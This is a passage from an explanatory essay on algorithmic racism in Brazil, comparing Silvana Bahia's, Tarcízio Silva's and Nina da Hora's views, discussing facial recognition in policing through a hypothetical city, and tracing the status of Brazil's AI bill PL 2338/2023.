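But Buolamwini was a graduate student when she tested the companies' products, not an employee. Her work is better evidence that it matters who investigates a product than that it matters who works for the company. A Black engineer at one of them might have found the fault earlier, or might have found it and been overruled.

*Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness* (2026) bears more directly on the reply. It reports a small experiment in which 27 pairs of software engineering students ranked proposed features, some of which put fairness at risk.

 

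Pairs with and without LGBTQ students generally rejected the risky features, but the 13 pairs that included LGBTQ students did so more consistently and made fewer mistakes. The students only ranked features and did not train a model, and the experiment did not compare pairs by race. In interviews for *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026), AI practitioners also named homogeneous teams as a warning sign of bias. The interviews show that this belief is common in the industry, but they did not test whether it is true.

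The reply works best for faults that people can notice by using the product, such as the soap dispenser's, which a Black tester would have found in seconds. A Black programmer looking at the hospital software would have seen risk scores, none of which looked wrong on its own. Obermeyer's team found the disparity by comparing the scores with the health of large numbers of patients. Finding such a fault takes access to the records and time to analyse them, as well as somebody who thinks to look.

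People do not always look for the problems that affect their own group. The ThoughtWorks notes warn editors that hiring Black journalists will not by itself put racism on the agenda, because Black people also grow up in a racist society.

### Models built abroad

Local hiring also affects only part of the technology. Rio's military police use face-matching software from a Russian company, and many Brazilian businesses build their products on language models that foreign companies trained. Hiring more Black engineers in Brazil does not change who chose the training data in Moscow or California.

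Ashoka reports that Google's top engineers in Latin America took part in PretaLab's training on inclusive leadership. But it also cites Google's 2021 figure for the United States, where Black women were 1.8% of the company's employees. Changing how Google selects interns in Brazil does not affect that figure.

Brazilian teams still make many of the decisions that determine how a foreign model affects people. They choose which product to buy, test it on Brazilian faces or in Brazilian Portuguese, set the threshold for an alert and maintain the records the system uses. In central Rio, faulty warrant records caused more mistaken stops than false matches did, and no foreign company keeps those records. To make these systems fairer, Black women need jobs in testing, purchasing and data management as well as in programming.

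### Jobs, power and new ideas

Even if hiring more Black women had no effect on how fair the systems were, Bahia's hope for new ideas could still be right, because people with different experiences may want to build different things. The evidence for this is weak. Cowgill and colleagues' result on errors suggests that men and women bring somewhat different information to a task, but it does not show that this leads to new ideas. The ThoughtWorks notes cite a finding by the consultancy McKinsey that companies with more ethnically diverse executive teams were 33% more likely to outperform others on profit. But profitable companies may find it easier to recruit widely, and profit is a poor measure of new ideas.

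The claim about jobs and power still holds without better algorithms, because if racism and sexism keep Black women out of the technology industry, that is unfair however the software performs. Women in ICT earned an average of R$3,375 a month in 2025, according to Brasscom, more than men earned in construction, industry, services, farming or commerce. Black women are more than a quarter of the population but hold 13% of the jobs in ICT.

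Protagonism requires a say in decisions as well as a job. At the 2017 panel in Rio, the city councillor Marielle Franco asked how Black women could get beyond symbolic representation and compete for control of public budgets. Brazil's ICT companies also employ Black people more often in junior jobs than in positions of power. Among employees with a recorded race, Black people hold 46% of assistant jobs but 15% of director and manager posts.

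## Brazilian scholars on algorithmic racism, and where Bahia stands

Bahia wants Black women to have power over technology partly because she expects them to build fairer systems. Other Brazilian researchers share much of her diagnosis, but some doubt that a better-built system would be fair.

Tarcízio Silva, who studies communication and technology, has the clearest documented connection to Bahia. In a September 2019 interview with Sesc São Paulo, he recommended her work and named Olabi among the groups trying to overcome the racist and sexist barriers that keep people out of programming. Later that year, Hercog and Melo quoted Bahia in an article that also used cases from Silva's timeline. Neither source shows that Silva or Bahia influenced the other's ideas.

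### Silva's wider definition

In the Sesc interview, Silva defined algorithmic racism as the ways supposedly neutral digital technologies incorporate, intensify and hide racism. His 2022 book, *Racismo Algorítmico*, defines it more broadly as the way that technologies, and people's ideas of what technology is for, produce a racialised ordering of social classification, resources and violence. This happens in a world shaped by white supremacy, at the expense of minoritised groups.

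A bank's software classifies people when it puts applicants from favelas in a high-risk group, and it affects resources when the bank then refuses them loans. A camera alert that sends armed officers after someone can lead to violence. Bahia's definition covers such cases only if skewed information guides the system, a condition Silva's definition lacks because he puts the cause in society and its institutions. At the book's launch, he told Brasil de Fato that algorithms have no will of their own and are used in discriminatory practices to intensify exploitation.

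One of Silva's examples is the spirometer, a device older than computers that measures how much air a person's lungs can hold. A false belief that Black people naturally have smaller lungs had existed in the United States since the nineteenth century. Suppose a doctor expects 4 litres from a white worker but only 3.4 from a Black worker of the same age and height. If asbestos has reduced both to 3.2 litres, the white worker is at 80% of the expected volume and the Black worker at 94%, so the Black worker looks nearly healthy. Silva said that in the 1990s a company used beliefs of this kind to avoid compensating Black employees.

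Bahia's definition can cover the spirometer, since the lower expectation is skewed information in a mathematical system. But unlike Silva's account, it leaves out the company's financial interest in keeping the error.

Silva's timeline lists reported incidents by date. A single offensive photo label looks like a glitch, but listing many incidents together makes it easier to see what they have in common. The timeline can't show how often they happen, because nobody records the thousands of labels that cause no offence.

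Silva adapted the idea of racial microaggressions to classify such incidents. Psychologists use the term for everyday slights, deliberate or not, that demean people because of their race, and Silva includes slights produced by software. Isabela Silva (2023), in *INOV(AÇÃO)*, cites his book's example of image software that mistook a thermometer in a Black person's hand for a gun. This fits the type of microaggression in which someone assumes a Black person is a criminal.

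C-Level Folha's *Racismo algorítmico é falha estrutural, não técnica, afirmam pesquisadoras* (2026) describes a more recent case. In 2024 a news site used an AI tool from the design company Canva to extend the edges of a photograph of Lélia Gonzalez, a Black Brazilian scholar. The tool added lines of cocaine to the table in front of her without being instructed to. The site's social media coordinator tried the tool on pictures of white people and did not get the same result.

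That is suggestive, but image generators vary from one attempt to the next. If this one added drugs to one picture in 20 regardless of the person's race, a set of ten pictures of white people would contain no drugs about 60% of the time. Canva told the newspaper that it could not reconstruct what had happened and that it had replaced the model in October 2025.

Silva says these cases are hard to discuss because of "double opacity" (*dupla opacidade*). People present technology as neutral mathematics, and they also deny that race is still a problem. In Brazil, this denial often relies on "racial democracy", the idea that the country has largely escaped racism. If a bank published its lending formula, it would remove only some of the opacity, because its managers could still insist that the gap between Black and white applicants had nothing to do with racism.

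Bahia rejects both denials when she says that no technology is neutral and that racism is the rule. Silva also explains how the two denials reinforce each other.

He also agrees with Bahia about the people who make technology, and told Sesc that companies whose employees are all alike are guaranteed to be incompetent. As evidence, he said that Buolamwini and a few collaborators had built a better training set than IBM, Microsoft or Face++, but the *Gender Shades* photographs were for testing programs, not training them.

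### Nina da Hora and computational epistemicide

Technology companies often respond to these incidents by promising more data and more tests. C-Level Folha reports that two Brazilian organisations, Instituto da Hora and Desvelar, consider such fixes palliative because the problem lies in how companies produce technology. Desvelar found that Google had stopped suggesting completions for the search "Black women are" in Brazil but had not improved the results. This structural criticism is compatible with Bahia's argument about data, since Juli Cintra, Desvelar's executive director, also says that a database with racist biases leads to discriminatory results.

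Nina da Hora, the computer scientist who founded Instituto da Hora in 2020, departs further from Bahia. In *Racismo algorítmico* (Felizardo, 2026), a Fast Company Brasil interview that shares its title with Silva's book, she worries that algorithmic racism can erase cultures as well as exclude people. In her fullest argument, *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (da Hora, 2026), she argues that even a facial recognition system with equal error rates for everyone would do harm, because the harm begins when the software turns a face into numbers.

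In the kind of system she describes, a program starts with a surveillance image of about two million pixel values. It finds a face, marks five points on it and warps it into a standard front-facing picture of 12,544 pixels. It then reduces that picture to 512 numbers, called an embedding, and measures how closely this embedding points in the same direction as that of a face on file. If each embedding had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score 0.96 out of 1, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would score 0.

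Da Hora calls this process computational epistemicide, which she defines as destroying the face as a "living relational surface" and replacing it with a numerical stand-in that institutions treat as the person's identity. Epistemicide first meant the destruction of whole systems of knowledge under colonialism. The Brazilian philosopher Sueli Carneiro extended it to the denial of Black people's authority as knowers, including their authority over how others know them.

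Da Hora's clearest example is the arrest of Robert Williams, a Black man in Detroit. When an officer showed him the surveillance picture, Williams said it was not him, and the officer replied that the computer said it was. The police held him for thirty hours. Da Hora argues that they gave the facial recognition match more weight than anything Williams could say about his own face. She doesn't claim that people lose the ability to recognise one another, or that all measurement is violent.

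It is less clear that the numbers themselves are the problem, since a passport also reduces a person to a few standard details. Da Hora says it is wrong to make people submit to this form of identification when they can't set the terms and have much to lose, but that identification itself is not wrong. If so, much of the harm depends on an institution's rules, which it can change. When Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024, it agreed, among other things, that officers would not arrest anyone based on a facial recognition match alone. This doesn't answer da Hora's objection to scanning people in the first place, but it gives more weight to someone who says the match is wrong.

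Rossini (2026), in *Estudo brasileiro examina falhas dos sistemas atuais de reconhecimento facial*, reports a test at the University of Campinas (Unicamp) in which three AI architectures all failed on the same faces. Da Hora describes this, too, as computational epistemicide. The shared failure suggests that swapping one model for another would not help those people. However, models with different architectures can share a fault if they were trained on similar photographs, in which case Bahia's simpler explanation, skewed data, would be enough.

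### An accurate system in one neighbourhood

The accounts differ most over a system that makes no mistakes. In a hypothetical city, a mostly Black neighbourhood and a mostly white one each have 100,000 residents, 200 of whom are wanted by the police. The police put all their cameras in the Black neighbourhood. The software recognises every face equally well, and in a year it leads officers to arrest 100 of the wanted people there and none in the white neighbourhood.

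More photographs of Black faces in the training data would not change this. As worded, Bahia's definition counts the case as algorithmic racism only if skewed information guided the system, for example if a program chose the camera sites using arrest counts from earlier, biased patrols. Bahia might well object to the cameras anyway, given her view of structural racism, but her definition doesn't supply the reason. Silva's definition covers the case regardless of how the police chose the sites, because the system helps distribute arrests by race.

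If the police moved half the cameras, they might make 50 arrests in each neighbourhood. That would remove the disparity, but the system would scan the faces of 200,000 people instead of 100,000, which da Hora would consider worse. Silva also has doubts. He told Sesc that people need to ask whether a technology should spread at all, regardless of how precise it is, and gave police facial recognition as an example.

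The same distinction comes up in Britain. London's Metropolitan Police says its live facial recognition algorithm has settings at which accuracy does not differ significantly between demographic groups. A briefing on the force in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) warns that the places where police use the technology can put an unequal burden on marginalised communities even if the software is unbiased.

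Pablo Nunes's case against police use in Brazil doesn't depend on errors either. He argues that the technology speeds up an already unequal justice system, and if he is right, a more accurate program will speed it up further. Outsiders also can't check who is on the police lists, so his arguments support stopping police use at least until forces publish that information. Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira ("Get my face out of your sights"), a civil society campaign that began in 2022, asks for a permanent ban in public security.

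In their defense, the authorities cite results such as the thousands of fugitives caught in São Paulo. They also point out that in central Rio, stops led to an arrest much more often when officers acted on an alert. If the police in the imaginary city looked for the same 100 people by stopping passers-by instead of using cameras, they could search far more innocent Black residents.

Da Hora accepts that facial recognition sometimes finds missing children and violent suspects, but she argues that exceptional cases can't justify a permanent infrastructure that scans whole populations, most of whom are not suspects and have not consented. Her argument is persuasive against Rio's cameras, where most of the arrests were for unpaid child support, but less so against a brief search for one missing child, which a court could authorise and then end.

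### Remedies and the AI bill

Bahia's main remedies are training, hiring and a wider public debate about technology. Training and hiring would do little in the imaginary city, because the police decide where the cameras go and a Black engineer at the software company has no say in that decision. Protagonism would have to extend to the public officials who sign the contract and write the rules for using the system. A wider debate could help, because residents who understood the system would be better able to oppose it.

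Silva relies more on the law. In 2019 he called for regulated procedures to keep problematic technologies out of the market and public policy, and for a right to clear information about the criteria behind automated decisions. Audits are an obvious way to screen out such technologies, but an auditor who compared only error rates by race would approve the imaginary city's system, because the problem there shows up in the number of scans and arrests in each neighbourhood.

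A ban would end both the false matches and the unequal placement of cameras. It would also give up the arrests that the police value, and it would not stop the biased street stops and photographic identifications that Brazil had long before the cameras.

Bahia has asked for public policies that help Black women enter technology and stay in it, but her essays and interviews deal much more with education, work and participation than with legal limits on AI. Any claim about her position on a ban or on Brazil's AI bill would be a guess.

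Existing law gives limited protection. *Protecting Persona Biometric Data* (2025) explains that Brazil's data protection law, in force since 2020, treats facial data as sensitive, and that the national data protection authority has warned of bias in the databases used to train facial recognition. But the law largely exempts data processing for public security, including by the police cameras.

The AI bill, PL 2338/2023, would go further. The version the Senate passed in December 2024 gives people a right to have unlawful discriminatory bias corrected, whether direct or indirect. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice disadvantages a particular group, so this right could cover an accurate system that the police use unequally.

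The bill would also prohibit real-time biometric identification in public spaces, with exceptions that include searching for crime victims and responding to imminent threats. The Senate's version adds exceptions for recapturing fugitives and serving arrest warrants. Brazilian police use the cameras mainly for these last two purposes, so the prohibition might change little in practice.

The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, could still change all of this. In June 2026 its president, Hugo Motta, delayed the vote pending talks with the Senate, according to *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026). A month later, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (Startupi, 2026) reported that the vote would wait until after the elections. On 1 October, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (Senado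 Notícias, 2026) reported that the Chamber was still discussing the bill, with 37 other proposals attached to it.

In June the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a narrower bill on the rights of AI consumers, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). The bill includes human review of automated decisions and audits against algorithmic discrimination. Because it is a consumer bill, it would probably do more about lenders than about police cameras.

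PL 1828/23 would allow facial recognition in stations, train carriages, streets and public buildings while forbidding mass surveillance, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara pode votar projeto que regulamenta uso de câmeras de reconhecimento facial*, which previewed a possible vote in July 2026. Those two provisions are hard to reconcile, because a street camera has to scan every passer-by's face to find someone the police want.
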